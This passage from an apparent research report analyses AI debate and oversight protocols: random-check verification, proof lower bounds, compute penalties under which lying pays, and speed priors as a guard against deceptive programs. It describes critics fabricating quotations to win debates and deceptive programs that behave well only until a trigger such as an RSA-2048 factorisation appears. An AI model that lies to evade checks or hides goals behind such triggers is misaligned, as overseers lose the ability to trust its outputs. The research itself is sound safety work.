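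Pfau suggested a way to measure how often stable arguments can be found. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking each step for errors doesn't show which one is in the textbook. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

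## How fragile arguments set a minimum price for honest checking

Checking a random subclaim exposes a lie quickly if the lie needs many false subclaims, as in the example of the published papers, but rarely if it needs only one. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a recursive protocol based on this difference. The first debater loses if the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the second debater checks subclaims at random. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can check such arguments with much less work, as long as the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask.

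### A debate with random checks

The debaters agree in advance on a depth d, a limit ρ on fragility, and a rule that works out the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. Alice then answers the original question, and each level goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers "true" or "false" to each. She loses if the rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what she said about the current claim.
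2. Bob calculates how fragile the split is. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the current claim.

After the last split, a human judge answers the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer was the same.

Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, which the agreed rule specifies. He never has to work out which of Alice's answers is false.

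### Measuring fragility

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims with the property that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity, which is the same quantity as the stability ρ of prover-estimator debate, is the solution of a linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums:

maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,
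with w_B ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem. Each block gets a weight, and the total should be as large as possible while the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most one. When the blocks are small, many fit without overlapping, so the total is large and a liar has many places to hide an error.

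Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same solution. In the dual, the weights belong to the subclaims:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i,
with t_i ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B.

Bob uses the dual weights to decide how often to check each subclaim. He gives each subclaim i a weight t_i so that the weights in every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion add up to at least one, and he keeps the total weight across all subclaims as small as possible. He then picks subclaim i to check with probability t_i divided by that total.

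For example, suppose a refund function counts as correct if its tax table is current and at least two of three test runs gave the right amount. Alice answers "true" to all four subclaims. The conclusion would fail if the table were out of date or if any two runs were wrong, so Bob gives the table a weight of 1 and each run a weight of 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so he picks the table 40% of the time and each run 20% of the time. He therefore has a 40% chance of picking the table if it is out of date, and a 40% chance of picking a wrong run if two are wrong. If he were equally likely to pick each subclaim, he would find the outdated table only 25% of the time.

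### Majorities and conjunctions

In a majority vote, the margin determines ρ. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method, and concludes that most do. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be wrong to overturn her conclusion, leaving at most 49 supporting papers. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33 papers, so the total is 66/17, or just under 4. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error overturns the conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

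A conjunction is a claim that holds only if every subclaim does. Each subclaim is therefore a sensitive block by itself, so ρ equals q. The last column below shows ρ^5, which determines how much computation it takes to check five levels of such splits.

| 99 subclaims per split | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 in favour | 17 | about 4 | 4^5 = 1,024 |
| Majority, 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |
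| Every subclaim must hold | 1 | 99 | 99^5, or about 9.5 billion |

The full tree has 99^5 leaves in all three cases, so random checks reduce the work by a factor of about nine million for the clear majority but don't reduce it for the conjunction. The primality debate belongs in the last row, because x is prime only if every claim that a candidate divisor does not divide x is true.

A claim that a conjunction is false is much easier to check than a claim that it is true. If Alice says that the conclusion is false because subclaim 7 fails, Bob only has to check subclaim 7, and ρ is 1. This matches the earlier rule about who has to search.

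### Why random checks catch a lie

Suppose Alice has answered the current claim wrongly and her split has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers to all the subclaims would have given the correct conclusion. Correcting the answers in B would reverse her conclusion, so B is a sensitive block and has a weight of at least one. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

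If he does, Alice has also answered the new current claim wrongly, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the chance that Alice has to defend a wrong answer in front of the judge is at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^−d.

Any weights Bob uses give the same guarantee if they satisfy the constraints and add up to at most ρ, even if they aren't the best possible.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. Running about 3,070 debates raises that chance to 95%. In general, about ρ^d × log n debates reduce the chance of missing a lie to 1/n, where n is the length of the question. For n = 1,000, this is about 7,100 debates.

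The number of debates grows by a factor of ρ per level, so recursion eventually saves work if ρ is less than q, the number of subclaims per split. Prover-estimator debate needed ρ² to be less than q. If q = 10 and ρ = 4, a tree with six levels has a million leaves, and about 12,300 debates give a 95% chance of catching a lie in it.

### What Alice and Bob pay

As explained earlier, honest Alice's time per debate is proportional to d × (T_D + q × T). With 99 subclaims and five levels, she gives 495 answers. If each takes as long as answering the original question, one debate takes her about 500 times as long as just answering, and 3,070 debates take about 1.5 million times as long. A liar can make up the answers but must still keep them consistent with the agreed rule.

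Bob mainly has to solve the linear program, which has one constraint for each sensitive block. A set of q subclaims can form up to 2^q − 1 blocks, so ten subclaims give at most 1,023 constraints, which a computer can handle almost instantly. With 99 subclaims, 66 of them in favour, there are 2^98 constraints, or about 3 × 10^29, which is far too many to list.

For a majority rule, Bob doesn't need the list. All the supporting papers play the same role, so he can find the weights with one division. For an arbitrary rule there may be no such shortcut, and even finding out whether any sensitive block exists is as hard as the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest problems in NP. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple but give no running time for the linear program. A developer could restrict debates to rules with known weights, such as votes and conjunctions.

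When Bob claims that a split is too fragile, he also has to show it, or a dishonest Bob could defeat every argument by making the same claim. He does this by giving the packing weights. By a standard fact about linear programs, he needs to list at most q blocks. The judge can use a simple program to check that each block reverses the conclusion and that the weights add up to more than ρ.

### The lower bound

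Li and colleagues prove that Bob and the judge together need at least on the order of ρ^d human judgements, written Ω(ρ^d), to check an argument in which every split has a fragility of at least ρ. The count includes Bob's predictions of human answers, so Bob cannot get below this minimum by doing the judge's work.

The proof treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the entire tree from the start, can ask Alice anything, and can choose each oracle query based on earlier answers. These assumptions all favor the checker. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true. The checker will query some leaves more often than others, and it is most likely to miss errors in the leaves it queries least. At any split with fragility ρ, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's queries. Applying this at each of the d levels gives a set of leaves that receives at most ρ^−d of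 the queries and whose reversal would overturn the conclusion.

In a second world, the human answers to those leaves are reversed. Alice's conclusion is false there, but she says the same things as before. The checker can tell the two worlds apart only by asking about a reversed leaf, and with m questions its chance of doing so is at most m × ρ^−d. To be right at least 95% of the time in both worlds, it must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. This minimum is about 922 for ρ = 4 and five levels, compared with the protocol's 3,070, and about 8.6 billion for the conjunction of 99 subclaims.

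The bound assumes that each leaf is a different question. If every step of a conjunction depended on the same library function, answering one question would settle all of them. Real arguments often reuse the same facts, so checking them may take less computation than the bound suggests.

It also treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another, so reversing a few answers leaves everything else unchanged. Trained models can do better when answers follow patterns. For example, a reviewer who has seen thousands of currency bugs will look at the currency conversion first. In the primality debate, the Miller–Rabin test similarly uses the structure of arithmetic, though only to show that some denial is false. Nobody has shown how to use such structure in human judgements to locate a false step.

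Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to drop the black-box assumption or use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They doubt that the algebraic methods behind the strongest interactive proof results can help, because those methods require access to the code of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement.

The theorem applies to a given argument, so Alice can use a less fragile argument for the same claim if one exists. The bound also doesn't settle UK AISI's question about which factors in the estimator's compute requirement are necessary, since an estimator only has to do well on average over many questions.

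### Verdicts on individual questions

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average. Whatever Alice says, repeated debates will expose a false answer with high probability. A user could therefore rely on the result for a particular pull request, provided the developer runs the repetitions.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater can play honestly and succeed whatever the other does. Bob can use the same weights against every Alice instead of adapting to her latest strategy, so the order of training updates matters less. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they report no training experiments. The guarantee holds for Alice only if she has an argument within the limit ρ and can answer its subclaims.

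A single debate still gives a weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice always wins, but a liar can win up to 1,023 times out of 1,024. The repetitions help only if one loss outweighs thousands of wins. That weighting is reasonable in the theory, where an honest Alice never loses.

However, human judges make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal work on debate treats human judgements as correct by definition. The paper instead gives guarantees that depend on how often people make mistakes when carrying out a check. If the judge is wrong about one leaf in 1,000, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 3,070 debates. She would lose about 0.1% of them and a liar at least about 0.2%, so the developer would have to compare loss rates instead of looking for a single loss. This requires more debates and a good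 estimate of the judge's error rate.

### One prover and no opponent

Bob needs no knowledge of the subject to play his part in this protocol. An ordinary program could calculate the weights and pick subclaims at random, so the second AI may be unnecessary. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed protocols in which a single AI, the prover, carries out a computation that includes many human judgements, and a verifier with little time checks the result.

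No such protocol can work for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies computations that consult a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random but fixed. It proves that for some t-step computations, a verifier needs on the order of t queries to the oracle, even if it can question the prover over many rounds and the prover has limited computation. When the result depends on every answer, a verifier that skips most of them will probably miss a single false one. The lower bound for debate holds for a similar reason.

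Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust. It is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. When a wrong answer changes which questions come later, only the wrong answers themselves count towards ε. Their cheapest protocol for this case works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
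2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle whether their answers are right.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, and the verifier misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. With ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the record has ten thousand entries or a billion. Repeating the protocol lowers the probability of missing every wrong answer.

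The cryptography protects only against provers with limited computation. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against unlimited provers, but these take more rounds, and the verifier's running time grows with the number of oracle questions in the computation.

If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the verifier needs only one query, even for fragile computations. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a single false answer changes the second polynomial almost everywhere. The verifier picks a random point and compares the prover's value there with the oracle's. This can work for a database, which a computer can convert into such a polynomial. It is hard to see how it would work if the oracle is a person, since most of the points don't correspond to any question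 in words. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple model could learn.

If every vote in the tree of five levels and 99 subclaims per split has a two-thirds majority in favour, reversing the result takes at least 17^5 wrong leaves, about 0.015% of the total. For this case, the table shows roughly how many subclaims each AI has to answer, and how many judgements people have to make, for a 95% chance of catching a lie. It leaves out bookkeeping and cryptography.

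| | AI defending the answer | AI attacking it | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion | 1 |
| Debate with random checks | 1.5 million | none, only weights to calculate | about 3,070 |
| One prover | 9.5 billion | no such AI | about 20,000 |

Doubly-efficient debate saves the most human work because an honest opponent has already predicted every human answer. Without such an opponent, people have to make more of the judgements themselves, and the single prover has to produce cryptographic proofs about the entire computation. The paper shows only that the time this takes is bounded by some polynomial. Debate with random checks avoids writing out the tree, provided Alice can answer high-level subclaims directly.

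The single-prover protocol needs more human judgements than random checks because it is equally likely to select any leaf. Bob's weights exclude the third of the subclaims that Alice counts against her conclusion. This improves his chances by a factor of 1.5 per level, or about 7.6 over five levels.

The two conditions also differ in scope. An ε-robust computation must be robust on every input, so a majority vote over published papers isn't ε-robust if even one question has an almost evenly divided literature. In the debate, Bob measures the fragility of the particular argument Alice gives, so close votes elsewhere don't matter.

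### Which real arguments are robust

Mathematical proofs are conjunctions, while empirical claims often rest on many separate observations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the optimistic possibility that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups. Debaters could then prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and use debate for the rest.

This would remove much of the fragility, because mechanical steps take little work to check, however many there are. The single-prover protocol divides the work in the same way. Its cryptographic proof covers all the ordinary computation, however fragile, so only the human judgements have to be robust. A long chain of human judgements that must all be right would still take a lot of work to check.

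Some important tasks have this form, such as Chen and colleagues' opening example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one passage out of 1,000 is harmful, checking 200 at random finds it only 20% of the time. Their protocol would work for a weaker standard, such as at most 1% of passages being faulty, but a client may not accept that.

Redundancy might make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects an honest argument from occasional mistakes. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and people judge each step correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all 100 judgements are right is about 0.6%. With nine independent judgements per step and a majority vote, that chance rises to about 99.7%.

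However, this redundancy doesn't make a lie easier to find. A liar can still concentrate the errors on one step, where five wrong judgements out of nine are enough to get it wrong. Before the change, one wrong judgement in 100 could overturn the conclusion, so ρ was 100. Afterwards, five in 900 can, so ρ is 900/5, or 180. The same would happen if Alice gave nine separate 100-step proofs and took a majority vote over them. Fragility multiplies across levels and is at least 1 wherever the conclusion depends on the subclaims, so adding a vote above or below a conjunction can't reduce it. If the 900 judgements instead counted as evidence in a single vote, ρ would be 2.

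To reduce the computation needed for checking, Alice therefore has to find an argument that relies on fewer steps all being correct, which isn't always possible. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since an argument that depends on every one of many imprecise human judgements deserves suspicion anyway. That reasoning is convincing for a claim about what the literature shows, but less so for a security review, where one overlooked flaw can make the whole system unsafe and a reviewer can't substitute a vote for the requirement that every step be correct.

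Nobody has measured how many real oversight tasks are robust enough, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also note that their verifier needs a full description of the computation to be checked, which rules out tasks that people don't know how to carry out. The debate protocol needs only a rule for each split, so Alice can work out the rest of the procedure as she goes. However, people must still be able to tell whether her subclaims would settle the claim above them.

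## What happens when debaters are charged for computation

Training may teach a debater to lie, even if it can win honestly, when honesty takes too much computation. Developers have reasons to penalize computation, since it costs money and keeps users waiting. The compute penalty λ is the reward a system loses for each unit of computation it uses.

### When honesty pays for one debater

Suppose the opponent's behaviour is fixed. Honest play earns an average reward r_H and uses c_H units of computation, while lying earns r_L and uses c_L. Training then favours honesty only if

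r_H − r_L > λ × (c_H − c_L).

In the hypothetical protocol A from the start of this report, honest play took 2,000 units of computation and lying took 20. If a win is worth 1, and the honest debater wins 90% of the time and the liar 60%, the average rewards after the charge are as follows.

| λ | Honest play | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 | 0.598 |
| 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.596 |

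The liar overtakes the honest debater once λ exceeds about 0.00015. A fixed computing budget can have the same effect without an explicit charge if a system earns its reward per answer. With a million units of computation, the honest debater answers 500 questions and earns 450, while the liar answers 50,000 and earns 30,000.

The condition depends on the difference in computation between the two sides, not on the overhead, which is a ratio. Protocol B's overhead relative to the opponent was only 1.25, but its honest side used 10,000 more units than the liar. With the same win rates, any λ above 0.00003 makes lying more rewarding than honesty in that protocol. If lying takes more computation than honesty, as it did for the coder who had to keep invented refund amounts consistent, the charge favours honesty.

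When a protocol's rewards are small, even a small charge for computation can exceed them. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and six splits, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/16,384. If honesty took 1,980 extra units of computation, λ would have to stay below about 3 × 10^−8 for the reward to cover the charge. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) describes a similar weakness in protocols that pay a computing service for correct answers, where an honest service may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. A protocol with a "utility gap" of u guarantees that a wrong answer loses at least 1/u in payment, so honesty remains more profitable as long as its extra computation costs less than 1/u.

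### A game of lying and checking

In training, the opponent adapts too, and charging for computation affects how often it looks for errors. In a simple game that illustrates this, Alice either answers honestly or lies. Lying takes her s fewer units of computation. Bob either accepts the answer or uses k units of computation to check it, and a check exposes a lie with probability p. Alice wins R if her answer stands, and Bob wins R if he exposes a lie.

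| | Bob checks | Bob accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice: R − λs; Bob: −λk | Alice: R − λs; Bob: 0 |
| Alice lies | Alice: (1 − p)R; Bob: pR − λk | Alice: R; Bob: 0 |

Suppose pR is larger than both λs and λk. If Alice never lies, Bob does better by not checking, but then Alice does better by lying. If she always lies, Bob does better by always checking, but then she does better by being honest. So in the only equilibrium, both choose at random.

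Alice is willing to do either only if the average loss from exposure equals what lying saves her:

checking rate × p × R = λs, so checking rate = λs/(pR).

Bob is willing to do either only if his average gain from a check equals its cost:

lying rate × p × R = λk, so lying rate = λk/(pR).

Some lying persists because Bob gains reward from checking only when he exposes a lie. If the frequency of lies falls below λk/(pR), checking loses him reward on average, so he stops.

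The table uses R = 1, λk = 0.01 and λs = 0.005. The values of p are the catch probabilities ρ^−d for ρ = 4 and d = 1, 3 and 4 levels.

| Chance p that a check exposes a lie | Lying rate | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4% | 2% |
| 1/64 | 64% | 32% |
| 1/256 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, a check costs 0.01 and gains at most 1/256, or about 0.004, so checking never pays and Alice always lies.

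Even in the first two rows, Bob has only a 0.5% chance of exposing a given lie, so training rarely punishes lying. That chance is the checking rate times p, which equals λs/R.

How often Alice lies depends on Bob's costs, not hers. If a better protocol halved s, Bob would check half as often and Alice would lie just as often as before. Lowering the cost of honest answers reduces lying only once they cost no more than lies, so in this game the cost of finding errors matters more.

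Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse a similar game for rollups, services that process blockchain transactions separately and post the results to the main chain. One party stakes a deposit on a result, and another can check the result and win the deposit if it is false. In their example, a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, and a successful cheat could steal $1 billion. The checker stands to lose $100,000 if it misses a false claim. It checks 99.9% of the time, and fewer than one claim in a million is false, because a check costs very little compared with the deposit and always exposes a false claim. *opML* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the outputs of machine-learning models.

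In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to find out what an AI will do. In their example, an investor deciding whether to entrust $100,000 to a company's AI can first test it for $7,000. In one equilibrium, the investor refuses without testing. In another, the investor tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing, and the company has the AI cheat 7% of the time. If the test cost half as much, the cheating rate would fall to 3.5%, but the investor would test just as often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the tester's behaviour stays constant as the cost changes while the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

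### What the game leaves out

The checking game assumes that Bob never makes false accusations. In equilibrium, an honest check earns him nothing on average after the charge for computation. So if the judge upholds even a few invented flaws, Bob earns more by inventing a flaw, which takes no computation, than by checking honestly.

Critics do bluff in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both the solver of mathematics problems and its critic, with a weaker model as judge. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely fabricated quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Critics became adversarial even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because their reward depended on the solver losing.

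A penalty for failed accusations would help if the judge rarely upholds bluffs. If the judge upholds 2% of them, a penalty slightly above 0.02 makes bluffing unprofitable. If it upholds half, the penalty has to exceed 1, which would also discourage an honest critic that isn't sure it can convince the judge.

The game also assumes that an honest Alice is always right. If she makes mistakes, Bob has a reason to check even when she never lies. With p = 1/4, Bob always checks if her error rate is above 4%, and this deters her from lying. If Alice improves and her error rate falls below 4%, lying becomes profitable again.

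Real checks also vary in length and quality, and some lies are easier to expose than others. Training may also cycle instead of settling at the equilibrium, since each side keeps reacting to the other. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by playing solvers against earlier and later critics and found no clear sign of them, but they didn't charge the critic for its reasoning.

### The general theory of costly computation

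Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, extend game theory to players who pay for computation. Each player chooses a machine, meaning a program, which receives the player's private information and some random bits and then picks an action. Every machine has a complexity on each input, such as its running time or the memory it uses. Player i's payoff is a function

u_i(t, a, c),

where t is everyone's private information, a is everyone's actions and c is the complexity of everyone's machines. A compute penalty is the special case in which the payoff is the usual reward minus λ times the player's own complexity. In an equilibrium, no player can raise its average payoff by switching to another machine.

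In one of their examples, a player sees a random odd number and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. In the version with a charge, the numbers lie between 2^100 and 2^101, and testing one costs $2, so the player should decline.

Guessing "composite" would lose about $27 on average, because about one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime. But primes become rarer as numbers grow, so beyond about 870 digits the same guess earns more than $1 on average and beats declining. A critic that has to pay for checking can likewise learn to report "no flaw" without looking, if flaws are rare enough.

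A charge can also leave a game without any equilibrium. Suppose rock-paper-scissors players are charged 1 for playing a fixed move and 2 for choosing at random. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and carries a smaller charge, so neither player randomises. But whenever both play fixed moves, at least one would do better by switching. The checking game would have the same problem if random choices carried an extra charge. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free and the players have finitely many deterministic machines and possible inputs. Free randomising is a reasonable assumption for language models because their words are already sampled partly at random.

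Full honesty can also require too much communication. In standard game theory, a trusted mediator can achieve any equilibrium outcome by having the players truthfully report everything they know. Halpern and Pass give a counterexample in which two players hold numbers of, say, 1,000 bits that are either identical or agree in at most ten places. The players earn a reward for working out which, but only if each sends fewer than 12 bits. They can do this by sending their first 11 bits, but they earn nothing if they send the full numbers.

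Charging for computation can also encourage cooperation. When two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, each gains by betraying the other in the last round. In theory, the same reasoning then rules out cooperation in every earlier round. But a player has to count the rounds to know which is the last. If the charge for the memory this takes is larger than the gain from the final betrayal, both players can do best by cooperating throughout. A charge can therefore deter dishonesty when the dishonest strategy needs more computation.

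The theory assumes that players know how much computation every machine uses and can choose the best one without using any computation to find it. But training has to search for good strategies, and in prover-estimator debate, finding the right estimator may be far harder than running it.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to charge Alice but not Bob. Any lying then makes checking profitable for Bob, so in the checking game Alice stops lying as long as pR exceeds λs. The developer still pays for Bob's computation, and Bob has no reason to limit it. Kenton and colleagues used a similar approach, penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit but not the critic's hidden reasoning. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic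 from fully explaining subtle errors.

A developer could also fix the checking rate in advance. With p = 1/4, if Bob chooses how often to check, he checks 2% of Alice's answers and she lies 4% of the time. If the rules force him to check 3%, she loses more by lying than she saves, so she stops. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) proposed letting an inspector announce such a random strategy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits, for example to detect thefts of nuclear material. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while any visits remain.

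That inspector benefits from good behaviour, but Bob earns a reward only by exposing lies. If he commits to checking at a fixed rate, he is charged for checks that find nothing, so he may only pretend to check. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) also finds that committing to a strategy isn't always in an enforcer's interest.

To keep Bob working, the developer could plant false answers. Mamageishvili and Felten note that a checker always checks if the designer posts false claims often enough. In the checking game, the share of planted false answers would have to exceed 4% for p = 1/4 and 64% for p = 1/64, and no share would be enough for p = 1/256. Bob might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mamageishvili and Felten's other proposal requires checkers to report at random times, which they can work out only by doing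 the computation. This can make everyone check, but on average the system has to pay at least the full cost of all the checks.

Raising the penalty for exposed lies reduces lying only if Bob receives the money. If Alice loses an extra 3 and Bob gets none of it, his incentive to check doesn't change, so the lying rate stays at 4% and he checks less often. If he receives the 3 as a bounty, the lying rate falls to 1% and the checking rate to 0.5%. But the bounty also quadruples what he gains from a successful bluff.

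Penalties can also deter honest debaters from challenging lies. In the forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed that a debater lose two points when the opponent refutes its argument, while the opponent gains one. A debater who challenges a lie then gains one point but loses two if the liar refutes the challenge, so challenging is worthwhile only if the chance of refutation is below 50%. If the debater is also charged 0.2 points for computation, the chance must be below 40%. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that a debater could lie and its opponent would concede for fear of a dishonest rebuttal.

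A larger computation budget for the critic reduces lying if computation is free. If the critic is charged for it, more computation reduces lying only when it raises the chance of exposure by a larger factor than it raises the charge. Suppose Bob, the critic, makes four independent checks at once instead of one, and each has a 1/4 chance of exposing a lie. His chance of exposing a lie rises from 25% to 68%, but the charge rises from 0.01 to 0.04, so the lying rate rises from 4% to 5.9%.

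If the extra checks carry no charge, a few can be enough to deter lying. With p = 1/256, two checks expose a lie 0.78% of the time, which lowers Alice's expected reward by slightly more than the 0.005 she saves by lying. Exposing 95% of lies would take 766 checks. Deterrence takes far fewer because lying saves so little, but such a small difference in reward may be hard to detect in training.

Adding critics can make false claims more common if the critics share the reward. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, going from one critic to twelve makes false claims almost six times as common, because each critic expects a smaller share of the deposit. The chance that nobody catches a given false claim stays at about one in a thousand.

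Training a critic also takes computation. Kenton and colleagues had to reduce the learning rate fourfold to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so training took more steps to reach its best accuracy than it did without a critic.

### If lies are only harder to find

Demski's post also raises the possibility that every argument, true or false, has a reply that would convince a human judge. Honest debaters could then always lose to a clever enough opponent. But if dishonest replies are harder to find than honest ones, training might still produce honest debaters. A model that already argues honestly would lose with its first clumsy lies, so it would have to become good at lying before lying helped it win. A compute penalty would strengthen this effect if good lies take longer to find than honest replies.

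Some evidence suggests that lying is harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. However, a model's beliefs can be wrong, and the finding doesn't measure how much computation a persuasive lie takes.

Shah objected that if every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty for sufficiently capable players. No scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could then make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski agreed, so the case for honest play now depended entirely on training finding it first. Honest play could lose that advantage as models become better at searching or get more computation.

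Another commenter illustrated much the same point as Brandolini's law with the short claim that only a god can explain where the universe came from. The commenter thought a proper answer needs a technical account of what makes one explanation simpler than another. In such cases, a compute penalty discourages the refutation more than the claim.

Demski had estimated that, under the proposed scoring, lying would have to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Strictly, because a debater can choose which lie to tell, the easiest lie would have to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Demski concluded that gaining confidence in the assumptions behind the training argument would be difficult, and became somewhat less convinced by debate.

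## Whether preferring fast or short computation favours honesty

If lying takes more computation than telling the truth, training that prefers fast programs should tend to find honest ones. AI safety researchers have discussed this idea mainly for single models rather than for debate. A preference for speed could give a system honest goals, make its answers honest, or keep its written reasoning a reliable guide to its behaviour. None of these implies the others. For example, an assistant that sincerely pursues its task may still guess wrongly, and a model that cheats may describe the cheating openly in its written reasoning.

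### Short programs and fast programs

A prior assigns each possibility a weight for how plausible it is before any evidence comes in. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives a computer program of l bits a weight of 2^−l, however long it runs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes an alternative called the speed prior, which gives a combined weight of at most about 1/t to all the results that no method can compute within time t.

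Schmidhuber defines this prior through a game of chance. A machine writes a random program by tossing a coin for each bit, and every new bit halves the time it may run. The machine can double its time whenever another toss comes up heads, but it has to stop at tails. To run a particular program of l bits for T steps, it needs l tosses to produce the right bits and about l + log₂ T more to come up heads. The program's weight is therefore roughly

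2^(−2l) / T.

Each extra bit in a program divides its weight by four, and each doubling of its running time divides the weight by two. The speed prior still gives more weight to short programs in general, but a longer program can outweigh a shorter one if it is fast enough.

Suppose two programs add up the numbers from 1 to a million. One is 100 bits long and adds them in a loop, which takes a million steps. The other is 104 bits long and uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes 10 steps. Solomonoff's prior gives the loop 16 times the weight of the formula. The speed prior favours the loop by a factor of 4^4 = 256 for being shorter, but favours the formula by a factor of 100,000 for being faster, so the formula ends up with about 390 times the weight of the loop. If the formula were nine bits longer than the loop instead of four, the loop would have more weight under both priors.

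*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proves that a variant of the speed prior can predict sequences from any probability distribution that a computer can estimate in polynomial time. But no computer can calculate the variant in polynomial time, and the known method takes doubly exponential time. These theorems are about prediction and don't address honesty.

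### Why deception might take extra time

In this literature, a deceptive program has a different goal from its training task and performs the task well only because that helps it reach its own goal later. In *Open question*, a post from 2018, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be deceptive. Christiano suspected that it couldn't, because a deceptive circuit has to work out that it should perform well for now, and a smaller circuit could perform well without this reasoning.

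Christiano did not find a proof. The natural approach is to show how to remove the unnecessary part of any deceptive circuit. But a circuit can be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find that part, even if a smaller circuit exists.

The intuition also covers only programs that treat the task as a means to something else. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai gave the example of human evolution. Working out every action from the goal of leaving descendants would take people far too much thought. Instead they like tasty food and making friends, which tended to produce descendants in the environment where humans evolved. A small circuit might likewise pursue convenient subgoals, and keep pursuing them in a new environment where they no longer serve the original purpose. Christiano agreed that this was important. In such cases, a preference for less computation could favour the wrong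 goal.

Yonadav Shavit's 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three kinds of program:

- An honest program contains a description of the task's goal and pursues it.
- A simple deceptive program contains only a very simple goal of its own. On every task, it has to work out that it must first get through training, and then what the task requires.
- A fast deceptive program contains both goals and checks which one to pursue. For example, it might look for the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody could supply during training.

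The table uses invented lengths and times to show how the priors rank these programs. Each weight is relative to the honest program's weight.

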